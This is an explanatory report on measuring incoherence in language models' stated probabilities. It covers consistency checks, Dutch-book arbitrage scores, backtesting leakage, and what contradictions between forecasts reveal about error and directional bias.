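# Incoherent probabilities in language models as a sign of bias when outcomes are unknown

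## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be incoherent?

People ask language models for the probabilities of events. A model's answers are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and incoherent otherwise. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts the Democratic party's chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election at 60% and, in a separate conversation, puts the Republican party's chance at 60% too. The two parties cannot both win, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%, but these add up to 120%. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, and we can tell this before the election result is known.

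Researchers would like to use such contradictions as a warning of error or bias when nobody knows the right answer. How well this works is disputed, because a model's answers can be perfectly consistent and still be far from the truth. These contradictions are common. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had fifteen models forecast stock returns and found incoherence in every one. The worst model was about a hundred times more incoherent than the best.

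### The rules

This report is about the probabilities a model states when someone asks how likely something is. A language model also computes a probability for each word it might produce next, and researchers can try to infer other quantities from its internal activity. These are separate quantities and may not match the probability the model states.

Four rules do most of the work. In the table, "B given A" means that B happens on the supposition that A does.

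| Rule | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 70% chance of rain leaves 30% for no rain. |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | If rain has a 70% chance, rain with thunder has at most 70%. |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | With a 70% chance of rain, and a 50% chance of thunder if it rains, rain with thunder has 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. |
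| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | If thunder also has a 10% chance on a dry day, its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. |

In words: an event and its opposite share out the whole 100%. Two things together are never likelier than either one alone. The chance of both is the chance of one times the chance of the other once the first is in place. And the overall chance of something is an average over the different ways the world might be, with each way weighted by its own probability. (With more than two ways, the sum just gets more terms.)

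Other rules follow from these. For example, "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so the conditional rule gives P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B), which is Bayes' rule. The election example breaks a combination of rules. If the Democrats have a 60% chance of winning, they have a 40% chance of not winning. A Republican win is one way for the Democrats not to win, so its probability can be at most 40%.

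A consistency check tests whether a model's probabilities for a small group of related questions follow one such rule. The simplest check uses a complement pair, a question about whether an event happens and another about whether it doesn't.

### Coherence and accuracy

These rules all compare a model's answers with one another. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the answers with ground truth, which is usually what actually happened. In some cases, such as a fair die or the questions in *Latent Coherence* (2026), the problem itself fixes an exact probability, so a tester can measure coherence and accuracy separately on the same answers.

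The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. If a model gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%, and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the score is about 0.163. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

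Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

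Summary scores like these tend to hide which way a forecaster leans. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) points out that a model with an average calibration error of five points could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. Directional bias is a systematic tendency to err to one side, for instance by rating good outcomes too likely. Noise is variation with no lean either way, as when a model gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Averaging many runs reduces noise but not directional bias. Noise alone can also produce contradictions, because two answers that should sum to 100% will rarely do so exactly if each varies by a few points. *Latent Coherence* therefore includes some questions in three wordings, to distinguish incoherence that persists across all three from the effects of phrasing.

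Coherent probabilities can be arbitrarily inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecast is absurd but perfectly coherent, so it scores zero on their measure of incoherence, which builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem about bets. Less extremely, a model might overestimate every chance of success by ten percentage points and underestimate every chance of failure by the same amount. Its probabilities for success and failure would still sum to 100%, so the bias would be coherent and produce no contradiction. Incoherent probabilities can also be more accurate than coherent ones. If the true chance of an event is 90%, answers of 90% for the event and 12% against it are incoherent, but they are far closer to the truth than a coherent 50% and 50%.

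### Why test without outcomes at all?

Most users care about accuracy, but measuring it requires knowing the true outcomes. Other measures are useful because those outcomes may become known only after a long wait or never, and the model may already have seen the ones that are available.

The best way to grade a forecaster is to ask it about the future, wait, and score its answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing new models as they come out. The long-range questions that matter most for planning take even longer. The 2024 paper on consistency checks came with 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers can already check a model's answers to these questions for contradictions, but they can't compute Brier scores until the questions resolve.

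Some questions have no outcome to wait for. Cho and Koshiyama wrote sixty short vignettes about invented people and projects, each with a question about success and a question about failure, such as whether someone passes an exam or does not. No real exam lies behind the vignette, so there is nothing to score against. They chose this design on purpose. With no outcome in play, a lean toward success or failure has to show up as a mismatch between the two answers, and ordinary forecasting error cannot muddy the result. (It also means that the method cannot see a lean that leaves the two answers summing to 100%.)

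The common shortcut is backtesting, where researchers ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. The model may have the answer from its training data or be able to work it out from the question. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is already known and must be no. A model may also know about events after the training cutoff its developer publishes. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a cutoff of October 2023, but when the researchers' prompt told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in the middle of that month. The researchers grant that this could have been a good guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

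The standard check for this sort of leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check does not work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where memory of the outcome could not help, and four of the five still showed the pattern that auditors take for leakage. A model legitimately has more information about the months near its cutoff, which is enough to produce the pattern. A small amount of real leakage can also improve a score considerably. If a model without leakage gives a 40% forecast for an event that happened, its squared error is 0.36. If partial memory of a news story moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the error drops to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that a 100% forecast would give.

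Backtests may still be useful. Zhang and Stadie also built better estimators, and with these they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious. Memory can also affect coherence tests on past questions. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a model that had memorised every outcome would show no incoherence. The case for tests that don't use outcomes is therefore strongest when the events haven't happened yet.

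### From Linda to language models

Psychologists were using contradictions to detect bias before language models existed. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared about social justice and had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. This violation of the conjunction rule is known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

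Professionals also rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts when they did not see the two together. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Because different people answered the two questions, no individual contradicted himself, so Tversky and Kahneman call this a conjunction "error" and reserve "fallacy" for people who compare the two events directly.

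Tversky and Kahneman argued that, outside games of chance, probability theory does not fix the probability of an event. It only constrains how probabilities relate to each other, so people who know different things may reasonably assign different numbers. But they took violations of those constraints to be a symptom of a broader tendency to overrate what is typical or easy to imagine. This inference matters for the later work on models because the symptom is visible even when the true probabilities are "unknown or unknowable". They also saw that the size of a contradiction can understate the error behind it. When asked how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", people gave a median estimate of 13.4. Other people gave a median of 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth place, which include all the "ing" words. Dividing 13.4 by about three would remove the inconsistency,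 but if only half of the "n" words end in "ing", the estimate needs to be divided by about six.

Critics have questioned the human results. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reran the Linda problem with mild incentives and found significantly fewer violations, and fewer still when people could discuss it with others. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's own problems, about heart attacks among men in a health survey, 65% of respondents broke the rule when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many men out of a hundred. So the wording of a question can affect whether people contradict themselves. Most recent language models seem to avoid this error. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on fifty conjunction items and found violation rates between 0 and 10%.

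*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned the approach into a general way of testing models that outperform people, where no human can say whether a given answer is right. The tester finds a relation that must hold among the correct answers to several questions, whatever those answers are. If the model's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, even though nobody can say which. For example, Argentina can't win the 2026 World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. If the model gives less, the tester can tell that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong without having to judge Argentina's chances.

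The tests began with chess, where superhuman models already existed. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who should win. Yet the engine Leela Chess Zero sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points. Large differences were rare: on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 criminal suspects, based first on their original records and then on altered versions. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one.

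The forecasting tests revealed far more inconsistency. The researchers put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They checked complement pairs, paraphrases of the same question, quantities that can only move one way over time (a sprint record cannot get slower) and Bayes' rule. Each check had a violation score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation.

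| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo, mean score | GPT-4, strong violations | GPT-4, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement pairs | 52.6% | 0.34 | 10.9% | 0.10 |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 0.21 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| One-way trends | 42.0% | 0.23 | 16.0% | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 0.28 | 58.8% | 0.25 |

Fluri and colleagues tested how much of this was noise by asking the identical question four times instead of using four paraphrases. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. They take the Bayes row as a sign that harder checks may continue to expose failures as models improve. That may be true, but the row is not comparable with the others. For complement pairs, the score is the gap between the sum of the two answers and 1, and a violation counts as strong if that gap is more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square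 root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as strong.

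## How is incoherence measured without knowing the outcome?

The standard method is to treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at them. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of not happening. Imagine that the model will buy or sell two contracts at those prices. One costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, and the other costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor can sell the model one of each for $1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the bettor pays back $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities had added up to 90%, the bettor would have bought both contracts for 90 cents and collected $1.

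A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities are incoherent if and only if there is a Dutch book against them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem in a form that suits language models, for any finite list of events with a stated probability for each. These probabilities are coherent if they extend to a probability measure on the algebra of the events, which is everything you can build from them with "and", "or" and "not".

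If a single distribution produces all the answers, then each contract's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets therefore breaks even on average, so it can't win in every case. The converse, that every incoherent set of answers has a Dutch book against it, is harder to show, and the argument comes with the linear program below.

A tester can look for a Dutch book without knowing the outcomes, using only the model's answers and the logical relations between the questions. But the search only shows whether a Dutch book exists, and noise alone would make nearly every model fail. The size of the guaranteed profit isn't informative either if the bettor can bet without limit, because selling a million pairs of contracts turns a profit of 10 cents per pair into $100,000. Researchers have therefore put limits on the bettor, and different limits give different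 measures.

### Ten checks

Paleka and colleagues test one rule at a time, on groups of two to four questions. They use ten checks.

| Check | Events in the questions | Condition for coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two answers are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, which must happen if A does | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
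| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; A, B and C | P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) |
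| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Some of the ten checks are much easier to pass than others. Consequence, And and Or only set limits, so a wide range of answers satisfies them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. (Cond requires an answer of 50% × 50%, or 25%, but the forecaster says 50%.) Passing all ten on varied questions is harder, and Paleka and colleagues expect this to require a consistent picture of the world.

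### How the questions are made

The checks need thousands of related questions, and Paleka and colleagues had models write most of them. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. GPT-4o wrote others from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, which would make "yes" the right answer too often, so GPT-4o also wrote variants with a detail or two changed. A question about a Tesla software upgrade in China, for instance, became one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. GPT-4o wrote the questions that resolve in 2028 from topics such as Australia or Switzerland.

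Any single question can form a complement pair, but most of the other checks combine two or three questions, which should be related. A model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check to avoid unrelated combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production. GPT-4o then wrote out the combined questions in full, each with its own detailed criteria for a "yes".

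Finally, another model call checked that each group had the right logical form. Its instructions for the Consequence check include examples to reject. In one, the first claim is that at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the supposed consequence is that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. The second claim is probably true, but it only follows from the first if the world has at least 6 billion people by then.

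The forecasters answered each question in a separate query. Most of them faced 5,000 groups, 500 for each check.

### Betting against moving prices

Paleka and colleagues keep the profit finite by having the bettor trade with a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that raises a contract's price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. If the bettor moves the price of an event from p to q, the profit is log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. So the bettor gains by moving a price towards the truth and loses by moving it away. Bets on a conditional question are cancelled if the condition fails. The score for a group of questions is its arbitrage profit, the most the bettor can guarantee across all logically possible outcomes.

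For a complement pair with answers a and b, this comes to:

score = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

With answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4472 and √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5477. Their sum is 0.9949, its log is about −0.0051, and the score is about 0.01.

The bettor does best by lowering the event's probability from 50% to about 45% and its complement's from 60% to about 55%. This earns about one cent whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the bettor loses 10.65 cents on the event and gains 11.66 cents on the complement. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 9.62 cents on the event and loses 8.61 cents on the complement.

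Paleka and colleagues count a group as a violation if its score is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a total of 110% to win the presidency, and they accept that some such choice is unavoidable. Near 50%, the score is roughly the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 has a hundredth of the score of a gap of 0.1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51, for example, score only 0.0001.

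Gaps matter more when the probabilities are extreme. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the total misses 100% by ten points, just as it does for 0.5 and 0.6. The earlier scores of Fluri and colleagues would treat the two pairs alike, which Paleka and colleagues think is wrong. The first pair in effect gives the same event both an 11% and a 1% chance of not happening. A bettor could profit a lot from that difference, and the formula gives the pair a score of about 0.057, more than five times the score for 0.5 and 0.6.

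Profits from different checks are also in the same unit. Suppose a model gives A an 80% chance, B a 50% chance if A happens, and both together a 50% chance. The first two answers imply a 40% chance of both. The score for this Cond check is about 0.01, the same as when a model gives an event a 50% chance and its complement a 60% chance. Paleka and colleagues can therefore add or average scores over all ten checks, which made little sense when each check had its own formula.

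Even in a common unit, some scores can't be compared directly, because larger groups of questions give the bettor more contracts to trade. On the questions about 2028, GPT-4o scored worse on CondCond (0.044) than on Negation (0.033). Paleka and colleagues also report scaled scores, which give the profit per question, and on these GPT-4o did worse on Negation (0.016) than on CondCond (0.011).

### Allowing for noise

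Paleka and colleagues designed another measure, which they call frequentist, to tolerate contradictions that noise alone could produce. A forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world might run it 400 times for each question and report the share of runs in which the event happens. The simulator is coherent, but the reported shares will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points for an event whose true probability is 50%. The answers for the event and its complement could easily sum to 97% or 103%, and it would be unfair to call this forecaster incoherent.

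The frequentist measure compares the gap with the amount of variation such a forecaster would show. For a complement pair:

score = |a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 avoids division by zero when a model answers 0% or 100%. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.1 / 0.70, or about 0.143. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold at 0.129, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed about one time in a hundred. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128, so they just pass.

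The figure of 400 runs was chosen without measuring how noisy any real model is. A model that answers 0.5 and 0.58 every time contradicts itself consistently but still passes this test. If a model's answers vary more than the imaginary forecaster's, it will fail some checks by chance alone. To separate these cases, a tester would have to repeat the questions and measure each model's variation, which Paleka and colleagues leave to future work.

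The two thresholds were set to agree on simple cases, and for complement pairs they do. On the questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of Negation checks by arbitrage profit and 61% by the frequentist measure. The measures agreed less on other checks, with failure rates of 60% and 79% for But, and 47% and 69% for ExpEvidence. A model's failure rate therefore means little unless the measure and threshold are also given.

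### A linear program

Andrews and Sarkar leave the prices fixed and limit the size of the bets instead. They begin with a list of all the outcomes that matter. For one day's return on a stock they use four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. They ask the model for the probability of each and then look for the bets with the best guaranteed profit:

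score = the maximum over bets b of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the number of contracts the bettor buys on it, which is negative if they sell. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The last condition limits the bettor to one contract in total, which they can split into any fractions. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve exactly.

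In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one happening. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The best bet is to buy a third of a contract on the fall and a third on the rise, and sell a third of a contract on either one happening. The payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of 0.0334, or 0.01113.

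The same number is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set of answers, where distance means the largest change to any one answer. In the example, raising each of the two parts by 0.01113 and lowering the whole by 0.01113 gives parts of 0.4111 and 0.3944 and a whole of 0.8056. The parts now add up to the whole, apart from rounding.

To see why profit and distance are equal, suppose the bettor faces an opponent who picks a probability distribution over the outcomes. For any set of bets, the opponent can do no better than to pick the bettor's worst outcome, so the bettor's guaranteed profit stays the same. By the minimax theorem, the result is also the same if the opponent chooses first. The bettor then puts the whole stake on the event where the model's answer differs most from the opponent's distribution, and earns exactly that difference. So the opponent picks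 the coherent forecast that makes the largest difference as small as possible. This also proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem, because if no coherent forecast matches the answers, the distance is more than zero, and so is the profit.

Measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss predates language models. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) traces this measure to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002, and the match between profit and distance to De Bona and Finger in 2015.

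For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor sells half a contract on each, collects 55 cents and pays back 50, so the score is 0.05. The nearest coherent answers are 0.45 and 0.55, each 0.05 away. With the logarithmic market maker, the same pair scored 0.01. The two kinds of arbitrage profit are not interchangeable, and multiplying by five does not convert one into the other in general.

| Answers for A and not A | Gap from 1 | Logarithmic market maker | Frequentist | Linear program |
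|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.05 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.05 |

For complement pairs, the linear program gives half the gap, whatever the probabilities are. None of the measures in the table shows the direction of the gap, so answers of 0.5 and 0.4 would score the same as 0.5 and 0.6. Tests for optimism keep the sign of the gap for this reason. Other work measures a residual in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

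The linear program's score for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models, averaged 0.0021, so on average its answers needed to move by at most about 0.2 percentage points to become coherent. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, averaged 0.1994, or about 20 points. Rounding can't explain even the lower score, because the models gave four decimal places and rounding to that precision moves an answer by at most 0.00005.

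Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, assuming the stock was still trading. Nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts yet, but their incoherence scores were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, several times higher than for the model's next-day forecasts.

### Single checks and whole sets of events

Testing one small group of answers at a time can miss a contradiction that spans several groups. Suppose three candidates are standing for one seat and a model gives each a 50% chance. Any two of these answers are compatible, since the third candidate could have no chance, so a test of pairs would miss that all three add up to 150%. The linear program detects the contradiction as a profit of about 0.167. To make that profit, a bettor sells a third of a contract on each candidate, collects 50 cents, and pays out at most 33 cents.

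Andrews notes that if a linear program testing the whole set of answers gives a score of zero, no other test of coherence on the same answers can find a fault. Dragonevskiy gives the general relation between testing small groups of questions and testing the whole set. A bettor who can only combine contracts within small groups never makes a larger guaranteed profit than one who can use larger groups. The limit on group size has no effect once a group can include every question.

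Testing all the claims at once, however, can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether an arbitrary set of logically related claims is coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in the worst case. The linear program is fast relative to the number of outcomes, but that number grows exponentially with the number of days. Four ranges over four days make 256 outcomes, and over twenty days they make about a trillion. The full test therefore suits a small domain, such as a few days of stock returns. Paleka and colleagues' checks apply to any news question that a model can negate or combine with another. They also cover conditional questions, which Andrews and Sarkar's program leaves out, and the checks on those questions tracked accuracy best.

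The two approaches also combine contradictions differently. In the linear program, the bettor puts the whole stake on the best available Dutch book, so ten unrelated contradictions of the same size score no higher than one alone. When Andrews and Sarkar pooled questions about two stocks, with no questions linking them, the score was the higher of the two stocks' scores. Paleka and colleagues average over all their groups, so every contradiction affects the score, but one serious contradiction among hundreds of sound answers has little effect.

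### Scores depend on the questions

Adding an event to the linear program can raise the score but never lower it. In terms of distance, the coherent forecast must be close to one more answer. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about what two stocks would do together, the score rose by 0.0024 on average, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's total score on the basic questions. Some of this rise could come simply from asking more questions.

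One comparison used eight questions in every set. Four asked for the chance that stock A's return would land in each of four ranges. In the "linked" sets, the other four split one of those ranges by stock B's return. For example, they asked for the chance that A and B both have a large fall, that A has a large fall and B a small one, and so on. These four answers must sum to the chance of a large fall in A. In the "dispersed" sets, each of the four joint questions was about a different range for A, so they didn't form a complete sum and the answers had one fewer equation to satisfy. Incoherence scores were higher for the linked sets by 0.00097 on average, and by 0.0021 in a similar test with one stock over two days.

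A model's measured incoherence depends on which questions it answers and which of the ten checks are used. On the website questions, o1-mini failed 24% of And checks and 65% of AndOr checks, so a benchmark with a larger share of And checks would make it look more coherent. Comparisons between models are fair only when all of them answer the same questions.

### False violations

All these measures rely on knowing how the questions are related instead of knowing the outcome. If the tester is wrong about how they are related, a coherent forecaster can appear incoherent.

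A question that Paleka and colleagues took from Metaculus shows how easily a coherent forecaster could be scored as incoherent. Its title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its detailed criteria allow a landing up to 31 December 2030. Suppose a model writes the negation from the title, as "no landing before 2030", and the final check misses the difference. A landing in June 2030 would then make the answer to both questions "yes". A careful forecaster who put the chance of a landing at 4% by the end of 2029 and 10% by the end of 2030 would answer 10% to the original question and 96% to the supposed negation. These answers are coherent, but scoring them as a complement pair gives an arbitrage profit of about 0.015, well over the threshold. A forecaster with the same beliefs who read only the titles would answer 4% and 96% and pass.

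Paraphrases can go wrong in the same way. The instructions for checking questions include two definitions of an epidemic of meningococcal disease, one with more than 15 infections per 100,000 people and one with more than 10. Meeting the first definition implies meeting the second. But if a model changed 15 to 10 while rewording a question, the result would no longer be a paraphrase, and a coherent forecaster should give it a higher probability. Averaging many answers wouldn't remove this error, because the fault is in the question.

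Paleka and colleagues could have lowered this risk by printing the original questions side by side and stating the logical operation between them, but they chose not to, partly because the unnatural format might change how models behave. They acknowledge that writing correct criteria for a combined question is difficult, and that only the newest models of the time could do it. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by building their events from numerical ranges, so that "falls in this range" and "does not fall in this range" are exact opposites. The drawback is that their results come only from stock returns, and they don't claim that the results apply to other subjects.

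## What does incoherence prove about error and bias?

If two questions really are opposites and a model's answers to them don't sum to 100%, at least one answer is wrong. The size of the gap determines the smallest error that could have caused it. Errors of equal size in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so they never produce a contradiction, however large they are.

### What a complement pair reveals

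Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening, and so a chance 1 − p of not happening. A model answers p + e₁ to the first question and (1 − p) + e₂ to the second, where e₁ and e₂ are its errors. Adding the answers cancels p:

(p + e₁) + (1 − p + e₂) = 1 + e₁ + e₂

So the gap between the sum and 100% equals the two errors added together, and a tester can calculate it without knowing p. At least one answer must be off by half the gap or more. If the answers sum to 120%, for example, the errors add up to 20 points, so at least one answer is off by 10 points or more.

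The sum doesn't determine how the error divides between the two answers. If g is the gap and t = (e₁ − e₂)/2 is the tilt, then e₁ = g/2 + t and e₂ = g/2 − t. The tilt adds to one answer what it takes from the other, so it drops out of the sum. Here are three pairs of answers about an event with a true chance of 50%.

| Answers for A and not A | e₁ | e₂ | Gap | Tilt | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
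| 0.7 and 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

The first pair passes the check even though it has the largest errors. The other two pairs fail by the same amount, although one of them contains an answer that is exactly right, so nobody could distinguish them using only the gap. The total squared error is g²/2 + 2t², and the check measures only the first term.

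This makes the gap hard to use as a sign of bias, because the tilt is much closer to what people usually mean by "bias". A model that overrates success and underrates failure by the same amount has a tilt but no gap. A gap arises when the model overrates both outcomes, underrates both, or gets one wrong without an offsetting error on the other.

The bound holds for any definition of the "true chance" that gives an event and its opposite a total of 100%. For a die, the problem fixes the true chance. For an election, it might be the best forecast anyone could make from the available evidence, or just 100% or 0% depending on who wins. But the bound isn't very informative when errors are measured against the outcome itself. Even a perfect 50% forecast of a coin toss misses the outcome by 50 points, so an error of at least 10 points is unsurprising.

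The same reasoning extends to larger groups of questions. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program scores a model by the distance from its answers to the nearest coherent set. The true probabilities are also coherent, so at least one answer must be off by the score or more. For Mistral Small 3.2, the worst answer in each set of 14 therefore missed the true probability by about 20 points or more on average. The score puts no upper limit on error, so GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts could be excellent or terrible even though its score is much better.

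### Incoherence without bias, and bias without incoherence

A contradiction proves an error, but errors amount to bias only if they tend to go in the same direction across questions. A model can contradict itself every day without being biased. Suppose half of all days are cloudy, and rain falls on 60% of cloudy days and 10% of clear days. Asked whether it will rain, the model answers 35% every day, cloudy or clear. Asked whether it will stay dry, it answers 40% on cloudy days and 90% on clear ones.

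All of these answers are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 35% of days and stays dry on 40% of cloudy days and 90% of clear ones. But the two answers sum to 75% on every cloudy day and 125% on every clear day, because the model uses more information for one question than for the other. The gaps cancel out over time, so neither rain nor dry weather gets too much probability on average. Andrews points out more generally that a model can be well calibrated on many events and still be incoherent. He also suggests giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

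Contradictions that come only from noise disappear when a tester averages many repetitions of the same two questions, one about an event and one about its opposite. If a gap remains after averaging, at least one of the answers has a lasting error. If the two probabilities add up to 110% on average across many different pairs, the model's answers are five points too high on average over all the questions. This is a kind of directional bias towards "yes", but we can't tell from the gap whether the model overestimated the events, their opposites or both.

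The reverse case, coherent bias, is a bigger problem for anyone trying to detect bias without known outcomes. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's example of someone who gives heads a 90% chance and tails a 10% chance. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they are wrong for a fair coin.

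More coherence checks wouldn't reveal the error, because a badly wrong distribution obeys the rules of probability as well as a good one. If the same person gives each of two separate tosses a 90% chance of heads, they should say 81% for two heads and 99% for at least one. These answers are consistent. Two heads is less likely than heads on either toss alone, 81% and 99% add up to the same 180% as the two single-toss chances, and the chance of two heads is 90% of 90%, as the rule for conditional probability requires. For a fair coin the right answers are 25% and 75%, so the forecast of two heads is wrong by 56 points.

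### A coherent forecast that does better whatever happens

So far incoherence has proved only that some answer is wrong. De Finetti showed that it also costs accuracy, in the following sense. Take the answers 0.6 and 0.6 for an event and its complement. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, which total 0.52. If it doesn't, they are the same two numbers in the opposite order. A forecaster who answers 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The second forecaster is going to score better, and we know this before the event. (These are totals for the pair, so the Brier scores are half as large.)

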